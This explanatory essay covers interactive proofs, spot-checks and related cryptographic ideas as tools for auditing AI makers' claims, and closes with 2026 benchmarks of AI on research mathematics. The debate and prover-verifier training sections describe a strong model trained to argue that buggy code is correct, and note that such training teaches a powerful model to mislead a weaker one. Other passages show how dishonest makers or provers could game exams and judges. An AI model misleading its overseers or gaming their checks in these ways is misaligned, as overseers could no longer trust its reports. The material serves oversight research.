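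Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the verifier shows the prover every coin toss. This is consistent with the graph example because the public version uses a different test. Publishing the coins in the original test would still make that test useless.

For graphs, the public test relies on counting. Relabelling the ring of six points gives 60 different lists of joined points, and relabelling the two triangles gives 10. A symmetry of a list is a relabelling that leaves it unchanged. Each of the ring's lists has 12 symmetries and each of the triangles' lists has 72, so pairing every list with each of its symmetries gives 720 pairs for either graph. Two different graphs therefore give 1,440 distinct pairs in total, while two versions of the same graph give only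 720, because both produce the same pairs.

The prover has to convince the verifier that the collection has 1,440 pairs. The verifier publicly picks a random rule, called a hash function, that puts every possible pair into one of 1,440 boxes, and names one box at random. The prover must then produce a pair from that box and the relabelling that shows the pair belongs to the collection. The box contains at least one pair from the collection about 63% of the time if there are 1,440 pairs, and about 39% of the time if there are 720. Over 200 repeats, the prover should succeed about 126 times if the graphs are different and at most about 79 times if they are the same, so a pass mark of 102 will rarely give the wrong result.

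Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, explain how Goldwasser and Sipser extended this to other interactive proofs. The prover has to show that the verifier would have accepted for a large share of its possible coin tosses in the original test. The conversion adds at most two rounds, but it requires a wide gap between the original test's chances of accepting true and false claims. Goldreich and Leshkowitz reduced the required gap.

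Nothing in the counting test is secret, but the timing matters. If the prover learned the hash function and the boxes before choosing the graphs, it could search for two identical graphs that happened to do well on the test. The verifier can therefore reveal its coin tosses as soon as it makes them, provided that the prover couldn't predict them when it committed to a claim. For the same reason, a lottery can pick the questions for an AI audit in public, once the maker has fixed the model.

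### What it means to know a secret

The graph test is about a fact concerning two graphs. A claim that somebody *knows* something needs a different kind of proof. For example, every public key has a matching private key, so proving that the private key exists would be useless. The prover has to show that it has the key, preferably without revealing it.

*Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) describes a way to do this, building on earlier work by Chaum, Evertse and van de Graaf. In an example with small numbers, every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1. If the prover's secret, s, is 7, its public key, v, is 16, because 2⁷ × 16 also leaves a remainder of 1.

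1. **Commit.** The prover picks a fresh random number r, say 5, and sends x, the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number e between 0 and 7, say 2.
3. **Respond.** The prover sends y = r + s × e, which is 5 + 14 = 19. Taking away 11 leaves 8.
4. **Check.** The verifier confirms that 2ʸ × vᵉ leaves the remainder x. Here 2⁸ × 16² is 65,536, which leaves 9, as it should.

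Someone who can predict the challenge can fake this without knowing the secret. An impostor who expects a 2 picks a response first, say 6, and calculates the commitment that fits both numbers: 2⁶ × 16² is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 8. The impostor sends 8, receives the 2 and responds with 6. The same backwards calculation produced a forged RSA signature on a gibberish message. If any other challenge arrives, the impostor has no response ready. A guess works one time in eight with eight possible challenges, and one time in 2ᵗ with a challenge of t random bits.

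An impostor can't prepare for more than one challenge without, in effect, knowing the secret. If the prover had received challenge 1 after the same commitment, its response would have been 5 + 7 = 12, which becomes 1 after subtracting 11. The responses to challenges 1 and 2 are 1 and 8, which differ by 7, the secret. In general, s is the difference between the responses divided by the difference between the challenges, using arithmetic that wraps round at 11.

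Schnorr proved that anyone who passes with a probability above 2 in 2ᵗ, noticeably more often than a guesser would, could use their own method to calculate the secret. They would run the method until it succeeds, return it to the point just after the commitment, and try new challenges until it succeeds again. The lower the success rate, the longer this takes. At 1%, it takes on the order of 100 times as long as a single attempt.

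In this exact sense, a prover "knows" a secret if an efficient procedure can recover the secret by running the prover repeatedly. The details of the definition are easy to get wrong. Bellare and Goldreich write in *On Defining Proofs Of Knowledge* that the commonly cited definitions were inadequate for some of their uses and kept misleading newcomers.

A tester can return an AI model to the same point in a conversation and ask a different follow-up question, which is impossible with a person. But for a subject like chemistry, no formula can derive the underlying knowledge from two good answers. Consistent answers to unpredictable follow-ups are useful evidence, but they aren't a proof of this kind.

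### A recording convinces nobody else

Anyone can fake a session by choosing the challenge first, so a transcript of a genuine session proves nothing to people who weren't there. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had used the same idea to define a proof that reveals only that the claim is true. In such a proof, the verifier could have produced an equally convincing transcript without the prover. Goldreich and colleagues show that a related proof, that two graphs *are* the same, meets this definition. They describe a program that guesses each challenge, builds a commitment to fit it, and discards the attempts where it guessed wrong. The program needs two attempts per round on average, and its transcript looks exactly like a real one, although it doesn't know the relabelling that turns one graph into the other.

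A video of an AI answering "surprise" questions has the same weakness, because viewers can't tell from the recording whether the questions were a surprise.

### Letting a hash ask the question

A live verifier isn't always available, and a proof often has to convince thousands of people later. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed calculating the challenge from the prover's commitment with a hash function, whose output looks random and is hard to control. In Schnorr's signatures, the signer commits to x, uses the hash of x and the message as the challenge, and publishes the response. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the result.

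However, the hash lets an impostor practise in private. In a live session with a 20-bit challenge, a guess works about once in a million attempts, and the verifier would notice the failures long before then. With a hash, the impostor can try a million commitments on its own computer and publish only the one that works, much as an exam maker could try seeds until one gives an easy exam. Schnorr therefore used 72-bit challenges for signatures, where a forgery would take about 4.7 × 10²¹ attempts, but thought 40 bits could be enough for a live session in which the prover must respond within seconds.

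The hash also has to include everything the prover might want to change. If it leaves out the statement being proved, a dishonest prover can fix the commitment and the response first, compute the challenge, and then work out a statement that fits. Programmers have made this mistake in real systems.

Mixing the live and hashed versions creates another problem. In a live session, a dishonest verifier could replace the random challenge with a hash of the prover's commitment combined with a message the verifier chose. The prover's response would then be a valid signature on a message it never agreed to sign. To prevent this, Schnorr had the prover send only a hash of its commitment in live sessions.

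In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a more fundamental problem. They attacked a standard, widely studied method of proving that a program ran correctly, which was also used in practice. For any hash function, they could construct a program and a valid-looking proof that it had produced a result it hadn't. The program calculated the hash itself, so it could compute the challenge in advance and choose false results that would pass it. They could also rewrite an ordinary program so that it behaved identically on every input, yet came with a valid proof of whatever output they wanted.

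In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that the result was exciting in theory but that he didn't expect practical attacks, because the programs involved were still highly contrived. That seems fair for ordinary signatures, but it is less reassuring when an untrusted prover supplies the program, as an AI's maker does. Choosing the test cases by a lottery held after the maker has fixed its model avoids this problem, because nothing inside the model can calculate the winning numbers.

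### Letting a rival point to the lie

A rival that chose 20 test cases freely could make any imperfect model look bad. A rival is much more useful if it has to point to an error in a specific claim.

Suppose a maker claims that its model fails 100 of 1,024 questions, when it really fails 150. The verifier asks how many of those failures are in each half of the list, and the maker says 45 and 55. At least one of those numbers must be false, because the true ones add up to 150. A rival points to a half where the number is false, the maker splits that half again, and so on. After ten rounds, a single question remains, and the verifier can show that the maker's claim about it is false by running that one test. With a million questions, 20 rounds would be enough.

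An honest maker always passes this check. If its numbers are right, every half it reports will be right too, so the rival can only lead the verifier to a true claim about one question. The rival may well choose a question that the model fails, but the maker has already reported that failure. Completeness and soundness are therefore both perfect, at least if the rival knows where the errors are and wants to expose them.

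Canetti and colleagues use this halving method in refereed learning, where a verifier chooses the better of two models with help from two competing provers. In their simplest version, which doesn't need halving, the verifier draws random cases, and both provers report each model's prediction and the right answer. If the provers disagree, the verifier checks one disputed value itself and then relies on the prover that was right. For proteins, this would require at most one expensive experiment, however many cases the verifier drew.

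Testing on random cases is a poor way to compare two very accurate models. If the models disagree on only one protein in a million, a random sample of 1,000 will probably include none of the disagreements. The provers can point the verifier to the disagreements, but a dishonest prover might mention only those that favour its own model. The halving method prevents this by letting the verifier confirm how many disagreements there are and draw a fair random sample from them. The sample size it needs doesn't depend on how rare the disagreements are.

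When an answer is either right or wrong, the chosen model's error rate is almost certain to be at most 1 + ε times the better model's, for any ε above zero that the verifier chooses. If the better model is wrong on 1% of cases and ε is 0.1, the chosen one is wrong on at most 1.1%. When some errors are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to 3 + ε times the better model's average error. The verifier still has to check the right answer in only one case, whereas with a single prover it would have to do so in almost every case to get a comparable result.

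All of this assumes that one of the provers is honest. If both provers work for the same company, or secretly agree to split the market, the verifier has no protection. Canetti and colleagues expect the methods to work with two selfish provers whose interests conflict, and note that a similar protocol for checking computations is already in commercial use with competing parties. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the methods would work with selfish provers.

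The version with the halving method also requires the verifier to know exactly how often each case occurs in the domain. Nobody knows these frequencies for the questions real customers ask, so the verifier would have to use the simplest version, which needs only a random sample of cases. The halving version can also be impossibly slow for the provers, who may have to go through the entire domain to find every disagreement. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method with the same guarantee can avoid this problem, assuming certain well-known problems are as hard as most researchers think. The simplest version avoids it because the provers have to examine only the sampled cases.

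### AI debate

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to arguments. One model defends an answer, and an opponent points to the step it considers weakest. The first model breaks that step into smaller ones, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for a human judge to check. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle the same large class of problems that interactive proofs can.

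Perfect play in a debate might take impossible amounts of computing. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a result that requires less of the debaters. Under suitable assumptions, a judge can verify any computation that runs in a reasonable time while consulting human judgment only a fixed number of times, even if the computation is very long.

Results with real models have been more modest. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reviews several experiments from that year. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but only slightly better than with no help. They suggested the gain was small partly because they hadn't trained their models to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues did train theirs, and found that training made judges more accurate in debates but not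 with a single adviser. These models were much weaker than today's, so the effects may now be much larger or smaller.

### Training provers and verifiers

Hammond and Adam-Day trained provers and verifiers together and compared several ways for them to interact. They started with small neural networks and graphs of about ten points. The verifier's network was too limited to tell all pairs of graphs apart by itself, but it learned to classify them almost perfectly when it could question the prover, for example by picking a point in one graph and asking for the matching point in the other. When the prover sent a single message and the verifier couldn't reply, the verifier improved little or not at all. Debate didn't help either, which the researchers attribute to the task being suited to questioning a single prover.

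Their main experiment involved checking code. They took two correct solutions to each programming problem and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. They confirmed that the altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o-mini then acted as the verifier, and the stronger GPT-4o as the prover. In the basic version, GPT-4o argued that the program was correct whether or not it was, while the verifier asked questions and then accepted or rejected the program. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained both models on the conversations in which they had succeeded.

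All the methods did better than a verifier that had trained alone. Questioning one prover and questioning two provers that couldn't talk to each other worked best, raising accuracy by about 11%. Questioning two provers also did best in the worst case, which the researchers measured by running each verifier ten times on every program and counting the programs it got wrong every time.

Debate did less well because the verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the debaters' unequal tasks. The debater arguing for rejection had to argue only that some line contained a bug, while its opponent had to defend every line as correct. A debate about whether a model is safe would be lopsided in the same way.

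The researchers changed the training, replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones. Debate then did particularly well in the worst cases. But average accuracy rose sharply for the verifier working alone and changed little for the interactive methods. Part of the original 11% advantage therefore probably came from training that didn't suit the lone verifier, rather than from what the prover told it.

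Hammond and Adam-Day say that their methods are far from ready to enforce safety in real applications. They also warn that, as a side effect, the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one. A company that used this training would need to be confident that the verifier was improving at least as fast as the prover's ability to persuade.

### When there is no exact statement to check

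Mathematical guarantees apply only to exact statements, such as that two graphs are isomorphic or that a program passes a given test. A maker's claim that its model has "graduate-level reasoning" can't be split into two halves whose totals add up, so a rival can't point to a false number until somebody restates it as a claim about a particular list of questions.

The last step also needs a reliable judge, though a few marking errors do only limited damage to a claim about a rate. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 of the 1,024 questions in the earlier example. The halving method checks the maker's total against this faulty key, so the maker could hide at most 20 failures, or about 2% of the list.

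A judge's errors matter more in long arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge would accept a false step at 20 of them. A dishonest prover needs only one false step to reach a false conclusion, and it can put that step in one of those 20 places. The opponent can point out the error and still lose. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well debate will work, because the prover can choose where the judge has to decide.

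A verifier can score a prover exactly by planting the answers itself, as Hammond and Adam-Day did with their bugs, because it then knows which programs are faulty without relying on anyone's judgment. But a seven-character change made by another model may not resemble programmers' real mistakes, such as misunderstanding what a customer wanted. A model could therefore find nearly all the planted bugs and still miss many real ones.

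## How large a share of the tests must be independent?

Real exams often mix tests from several sources. A maker might announce a score on 100 questions, 20 of which an outside group drew at random after the maker had fixed its model. The maker chose the other 80 and made sure that the model passed them. If s is the independent share and p is the model's true success rate, the average score on such an exam is

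(1 − s) + s × p.

With s = 20% and p = 60%, that is 80% + 12%, or 92%. The maker's questions raise the score, and they also make good and poor models look alike:

| Independent share of the exam | Score if the true rate is 60% | Score if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 20% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the claim is that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, the maker would pick tasks that the model fails. The average score would then be s × p, where s is the share of tests chosen independently and p is the model's success rate on those tests. If 20% of the tests were independent, a model that succeeds at 60% of the dangerous tasks would score 12%.

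### If nobody can tell which tests were independent

A reader who knows s can reverse the formula. In the example, all eight failures must be among the 20 independent questions, so the model passed 12 of those 20. A pass mark of 96 out of 100 on the mixed exam is therefore equivalent to 16 out of 20 on the independent questions.

The answer depends heavily on s, though. If 30 of the questions were independent, eight failures would mean 22 passes out of 30, or 73%. If all 100 were independent, the best estimate would be 92%. A reader who doesn't know s can't choose between these estimates.

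If s is the independent share of the exam and p is the model's true pass rate, the mixed score is too high by (1 − s) × (1 − p) on average. To keep that error to at most five percentage points, at least 50% of the exam must be independent if the true rate is 90%, and at least 87.5% if it is 60%. A worse model requires a larger independent share, and nobody knows how bad the model is before the exam, so the only safe course with an unmarked exam is to make nearly all of it independent.

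### If the verifier knows which tests are its own

When each question is marked with its source, the verifier can ignore the maker's questions and score the rest. The chance of catching a problem then depends on the number of independent tests, not on their share of the exam. If a model fails 5% of cases, the probability that 90 independent tests all miss the problem is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, whether the full exam has 100 questions or 9,000. A rule that 20% of every exam must be independent would be a poor substitute, because a 50-question exam would then need only ten independent tests, which would reveal a failure only about 40% of the time.

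FrontierMath's held-out set was about a sixth of the benchmark, but it had only 50 problems, too few to measure a success rate precisely.

The verifier should be able to see which questions are marked as independent, but the maker should not see this until the answers have been submitted. Otherwise, the maker might allow the AI more attempts or more computing power on those questions than a customer would get.

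### Drawing the cases and scoring them are separate jobs

In these examples the verifier both draws the independent cases and scores them. Scoring is often the expensive part, because it can mean paying a doctor or a lawyer to read every answer. Couteau and colleagues prove that an untrusted maker can do most of the scoring.

Their result concerns rate claims with a tolerance gap, g. If the verifier should accept claims that are up to one percentage point off and reject claims that are more than six points off, g is five points. The simplest method that achieves the result is a spot-check:

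1. The verifier draws about 1/g² cases at random and sends them to the maker.
2. The maker runs the model on all of them, scores the answers and reports every result.
3. The verifier confirms that the average of the reported results is close enough to the claim.
4. The verifier picks about 1/g of the cases at random, runs and scores those itself, and rejects the claim if any result differs from the maker's report.

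To see why so few rechecks are enough, suppose the verifier sends 400 cases and the model passes 240 of them, or 60%. Each failure reported as a pass raises the average by 1/400, so the maker needs 20 false reports to reach 65%. In general, to raise the average by g, the maker must falsify the results of at least a share g of the cases. The maker doesn't know which cases the verifier will recheck, so each recheck finds a false report with probability at least g, and the probability that k rechecks all miss is at most (1 − g)ᵏ. For g = 5% and k = 60, that is about 4.6%. Bigger lies are much easier to catch. To raise 60% to 90%, the maker must falsify 30% of the cases, and ten rechecks would miss all of those less than 3% of the time.

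A full guarantee needs larger numbers, because the sample's success rate will also differ from the domain's by chance, and the gap has to cover both errors. The proof by Couteau and colleagues leaves a quarter of the gap for false reports. The table applies their sample-size formula to the spot-check, allowing a 5% chance of an unlucky sample and a 5% chance that the rechecks miss a lie:

| Tolerance gap | Cases the maker scores | Cases the verifier rechecks | Share rechecked |
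|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2,952 | 119 | 4.0% |
| 5 points | 11,805 | 239 | 2.0% |
| 1 point | 295,111 | 1,197 | 0.4% |

These figures are cautious, and a sharper calculation would lower them, but the exact values matter less than the pattern. Narrowing the gap from ten points to one multiplies the maker's work by 100 and the verifier's by only ten, so the verifier scores a smaller share as the claim gets more precise.

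The 2% refers to scoring. The verifier drew all 11,805 cases, so the figure does not show that only 2% of an exam has to be independent. If the maker had picked the cases, it could have reported every result truthfully and still got any score it wanted.

The maker has to commit to its reports before it learns which cases the verifier will recheck, or it could lie about the rest. A public lottery can select both the exam cases and the rechecks, but the draw for the rechecks has to take place after the maker has reported.

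Neither number can be much smaller. Suppose a claim is true of a model, and the model's results are then changed on a random few percent of cases, just enough to make the claim false. A dishonest maker can keep reporting the old results, and the verifier will notice only if it rechecks a changed case, which takes about 1/g attempts. Couteau and colleagues also prove that the two sides together must evaluate about 1/g² cases. They show that an honest maker's risk of occasionally failing through bad luck can't be removed by any method that tests only a small part of a large domain, for claims well away from 0 and 100%.

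The spot-check already needs as few evaluations as possible, up to a constant factor. Couteau and colleagues' own protocol mainly reduces how much the maker has to send. The maker reports only a total and then splits it repeatedly, as in the halving method for competing provers. With no rival to point out the false half, the verifier picks a half at random each time. Suppose the maker claims 700 passes out of 1,000 and the truth is 600. If it puts all 100 extra passes in one half, the verifier has a 50% chance of picking that half, where the claim is 20 points too high, and a 50% chance of picking the half where the claim is true. The average excess stays at ten points after every split, so the verifier ends at a false claim about a single case at least 10% of the time. The verifier then repeats the process.

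Spot-checks also work for other calculations that take a lot of compute. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses one to check estimates of how training data affected a model. It cuts the verifier's work from about 1/ε³ computations to about 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

### Why the verifier has to draw real cases itself

The maker can do most of the scoring, but the verifier must still draw test cases itself. Couteau and colleagues prove that when the domain is a real population, such as a hospital's patients, the verifier must collect about 1/g² fresh cases, however long it communicates with the maker.

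The proof compares two worlds. In one, the model is right for 90% of patients and the maker honestly claims 90%. In the other, the model is right for 80%, but the maker still claims 90% and invents whatever data it needs to make its messages follow the same pattern as in the first world. The messages therefore can't help the verifier tell the worlds apart. Only the data from the verifier's own patients differ, so the verifier needs as many of those patients as it would to tell an 80% rate from a 90% one without the maker's help.

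The theorem is more useful for judging how the required number of cases grows as the gap shrinks than for finding the exact number. For a claim of 60%, a gap of five points and error probabilities of at most 10%, it proves that at least 31 cases are needed, while the table gives 11,805. The true requirement lies somewhere between the two. Halving the gap requires about four times as many cases with any method.

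Rates close to 0 or 100% are an exception. If the maker claims that its model never fails, the verifier can reject the claim at the first failure, so about 1/g cases are enough.

How hard the requirement is to meet depends on who holds the data. A hospital can easily draw its own patients' records and leave the maker to do most of the evaluation. An outside auditor of a chatbot has a harder time because customers' questions are usually stored on the maker's servers. If the maker supplies what it says is a random sample, the maker is choosing the test cases, which is the one job the auditor can't delegate. A trusted auditor could collect and publish a sample, but then everybody has to trust that auditor, and the sample is only valid for testing models that makers finalized before it was published.

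### What a public generator saves, and what it costs

If a public program generates the cases from a seed that nobody can influence, the verifier no longer has to collect cases, because anyone can reproduce them by running the program. The verifier runs it only for the roughly 1/g cases that it rechecks.

The maker can also run the model once on the public cases and use the outputs to support many claims, such as those about its accuracy and its rates of harmful and useful answers. With a gap of five points, Couteau and colleagues' formula calls for 11,805 cases for one claim and 26,541 for 100 claims. If a claim depends on human judgment, however, somebody still has to pay the judges.

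However, the result covers only generated cases, so somebody still has to check how well they match real ones. That check can require many samples. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) study which facts about a dataset an untrusted prover can demonstrate to a verifier with few samples. To confirm that two sources produce k kinds of case with the same frequencies, the verifier needs at least on the order of √k samples, or about 1,000 for a million kinds. Confirming that the sources are very different takes only a constant number of samples, however large k is.

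The test for two different graphs suggests why a critic can show that a generator is unrealistic much more easily than its designer can show that it is realistic. A verifier could use a secret coin toss to decide whether to show the prover a real case or a generated one, then ask which it is. A prover that knows both sources will usually be right if they differ a lot, but no prover can do better than chance if they are identical.

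### When the judges disagree

The spot-check rejects a maker after one false report, which would be unfair if the two sides' judges sometimes score the same answer differently. Suppose the judges disagree on 2% of cases. The maker claims that 90% of its model's answers are harmless, and the verifier wants to reject if the true rate, according to the maker's judges, is below 85%.

If the claimed rate of 90% is true and the judges disagree on 2% of cases, the verifier's judges could put the rate as low as 88%. If the true rate is 85%, they could put it as high as 87%. The verifier therefore has to tell 88% from 87%, a gap of one point instead of five. In general, a disagreement rate of κ reduces a gap of g to g − 2κ. If the judges disagreed on 3% of cases, the two ranges would overlap, and no amount of testing could reliably tell the two rates apart.

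Couteau and colleagues deal with this by counting mismatches between the maker's reports and the verifier's scores. An honest maker's reports mismatch on at most about 2% of the sample, while those of a maker lying about the rate mismatch on at least about 3%, so the verifier rejects if more than 2.5% of its rechecks mismatch. Telling 2% from 3% takes many cases. Under their formulas, the 2% disagreement makes both sides' work 25 times larger than it would be with no disagreement.

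For ratings on a scale, small differences are common and usually harmless, so a variant of the method ignores differences below a set size. In one of the paper's examples, where the two sides' scores always differ by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the variant needs about a twentieth as many rechecks.

The verifier has to know κ in advance, because the method doesn't measure it. A maker would benefit from exaggerating it, since assuming more disagreement allows more mismatches. Having both sets of judges score the same neutral sample beforehand would give a fairer estimate. The verifier certifies the rate according to the maker's judges, so clear scoring instructions still matter a great deal.

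### When the model doesn't stay fixed

All of this assumes that the model stays the same from the draw to the last recheck. Couteau and colleagues' framework does not cover a maker that changes the model after seeing the cases, and they call connecting their methods with research on that problem one of the most important directions for future work. A published fingerprint of the model's files partly addresses the problem, but a verifier who can reach the model only over the internet also needs assurance that those files are producing the answers.

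A model's results can also vary between runs when nobody has changed the model. In the earlier example, the model succeeds at each task in 60% of runs, so if the maker and the verifier each run a task once, their results will differ 48% of the time even if both report them honestly. The parties could fix the random numbers that the model uses, so that a rerun gives the same answer. The verifier could instead rescore the maker's saved answers, but it would then have to trust the maker's claim that the model wrote them.

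### Checking that a model is close to the best available

A customer may want to know whether a model's error rate is good, as well as what it is. Suppose a company sells a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and it is wrong 15% of the time. A hospital can confirm the 15% with a modest random sample, but the sample doesn't show whether another model of the same type could be wrong only 5% of the time.

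*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a precise task called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. The verifier should accept a model only if its error rate is within ε of the best rate that any model in an agreed class could achieve. The aim is to do this with much less data than training a good model from scratch would take.

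The hard part is showing that no model in the class does much better. For simple classes, the prover can show this with a short certificate. Suppose every model in the class predicts that patients will return if their risk score is above some cut-off. The company points out that 15% of all patients scored below 40 and returned, while another 15% scored above 60 and did not. Any cut-off below 40 gets the high-scoring group wrong, and any cut-off of 40 or more gets the low-scoring group wrong, so every model in the class is wrong at least 15% of the time. The hospital only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups, which it can do with a small sample of its own patients.

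Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to models that combine d separate cut-offs. Training such a model takes on the order of d cases, while verifying it takes on the order of √d. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, for d = 10,000 the hospital would need data from about 100 patients instead of 10,000. Their guarantee was weaker than the definition above, because it allowed up to twice the best error rate plus ε. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) removed the factor of two.

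They also proved that the saving can't be larger. For any class, the verifier needs at least about √d/ε² labelled cases of its own. Here d now stands for the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. For some classes, verification takes about as many cases as training, so there is almost no saving.

The verifier can do better if cases are easy to get, correct labels are hard to get, and every case has a single right label that the prover can look up. In the method Canetti and colleagues describe, the verifier sends the prover thousands of unlabelled cases to label. Among them it hides a few cases whose labels it already has, and it uses these to check the replies. This reverses the mixed exam, because the verifier now knows which cases are its own and the prover doesn't. If 5% of the prover's labels were false, 60 hidden cases would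 reveal this about 95% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the spot-check. The verifier then trains its own model on the labels, using a training method that can tolerate the few false ones that still get through.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each case has one right label, a constant number of labelled cases is enough for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. No real company has that, so the result mostly shows why the theory has to limit the honest prover as well as the verifier. The result doesn't contradict Mutreja and Shafer's minimum, because that minimum allows for two patients with identical records and different outcomes.

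### A certificate that any customer can check

A company with 1,000 customers may not want to take part in 1,000 interactive proofs. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a proof that the company publishes once and each customer checks against its own data.

This check works for training methods that learn only from averages over the data, such as the average error after each adjustment. The choice of each average may depend on the earlier results, so the data the company needs to estimate k averages accurately grows roughly with √k, as with a reused test set. The company publishes all k results. A customer reruns the method with those results to find out which averages it used, then checks every result against one batch of the customer's own data. Because the published results fix the choice of averages before the customer checks them,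 the data the customer needs grows only with log k.

If the answers hold up, the result is valid for the *customer's* population with high probability, even if the company trained on very different people. This matters to a hospital, for example, because it cares about its own patients. The approach saves data but not computing, because the customer has to repeat the steps of the training method. For the largest AI models, almost no one would be able to do that.

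### Mostly untrusted data and a small trusted set

A verifier may also have many unlabeled results, most of which may be false. Suppose 100 laboratories each report a model's success rates in 50 subjects, but only 20 of the laboratories are honest. The other 80 could form four groups of 20, each agreeing on a different false set of rates. The verifier could not tell from the reports which of the five groups to believe.

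Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied the general case in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). If the genuine share α is half or less, no method can always find the right answer. But for many problems, a method can produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. In the example, the list would have about five entries (1/α). False reports that resemble the genuine ones can shift an estimate only slightly, while those that differ a lot form a separate group.

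An evaluator can then use a small trusted set to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect about log m trusted data points to be enough to choose among m candidates, so going from five candidates to 25 would only double the number needed. When the answer has many parts, such as 50 success rates, choosing from the list can take far less trusted data than measuring every part from scratch.

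It is much less useful for a single success rate, because individual passes and failures don't form recognisable groups. A result of 92 passes and eight failures looks the same whoever picked the questions, so the verifier would do better to rely on its trusted tests alone.

The accuracy can also be poor. When the genuine share α is half or less, the guaranteed bound on the error is roughly the spread of individual data points divided by √α, which is more than twice the spread when α is 20%. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answer chosen from the list using trusted data was inaccurate too. α must also be above zero, and if one maker supplied the whole collection, it may contain no genuine data.

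### The requirement, case by case

The table gives the requirement for checking a rate claim with a tolerance gap g, ignoring constants. As before, κ is the share of cases on which the two sides' judges disagree.

| Situation | Independent cases in the exam | Cases the verifier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Marked sources, verifier scores alone | 1/g² | 1/g² |
| Unmarked sources, known share s, model passes all the maker's picks | 1/g², in an exam of 1/(sg²) | The whole exam |
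| Unmarked sources, unknown share | Nearly the whole exam | The whole exam |
| Real data, maker scores first | 1/g², which the verifier draws | 1/g |
| Generated data, maker scores first | 1/g², which a public seed selects | 1/g |
| Maker scores first, judges disagree | 1/(g − 2κ)² | g/(g − 2κ)² |
| Claim of no failures, real data | 1/g | 1/g |

When a company publishes one combined score from its own tests and an outside group's, readers can't tell which results came from which source or what share of the tests were independent. The company could fix this without running more tests by publishing the outside group's results separately.

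## What did different ways of choosing problems show about AI in mathematics in 2026?

In 2026, several groups measured how well AI could solve research problems in mathematics, and they chose the problems in different ways. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results in October (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). For First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the organisers collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems that Thomas Bloom had picked from those posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted how many of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been solved in the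 previous six months.

| | Who chose the problems | Who ran the test | Models and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | OpenAI | One unreleased model; about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per published result | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems (9%) |
| First Proof, October | Mathematicians, from their own work | The organisers | Five systems, 24 hours each; $36 for GPT-6 Astra, $1,888 for the best system | 7 of 10 for Astra, 9 of 10 for the best system |
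| FrontierMath Erdős, September | Thomas Bloom, from 652 open problems | Epoch AI | Five models, $300 and 72 hours per problem | 2 of 68 for GPT-6 Astra (3%), none for the other four |
| Most-discussed problems, December | Nobody directly; the ranking uses mentions in papers | Nobody; the count includes solutions from any source | Any model, any budget | 32 of 100 |

These figures can all be right. They describe different models, working with different budgets, on problems that were nowhere near equally hard.

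### Ten successes and an unknown number of failures

Until the autumn, most of the evidence about AI in research mathematics came from announcements of successes. The Fields Medallist Terence Tao criticised this in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, in a passage that Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also objected that announcements often leave out how much computing a result took, how much people steered the model, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

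OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The company put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. But, as Willison (2026) pointed out, it did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like these as an "existence proof", which seems the right way to read them.

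### How many of the 4,000 problems did OpenAI solve?

OpenAI's October release partly addressed Tao's criticism because it included a denominator, 4,000. The 722 papers fall into 372 groups, which is 9.3% of that total.

The rate is lower under stricter definitions of success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions alone come to about 234, or 5.9% of the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried. The paper also reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. If that is a share of the 372, about 156 had a computer-checked proof, or 3.9% of the 4,000.

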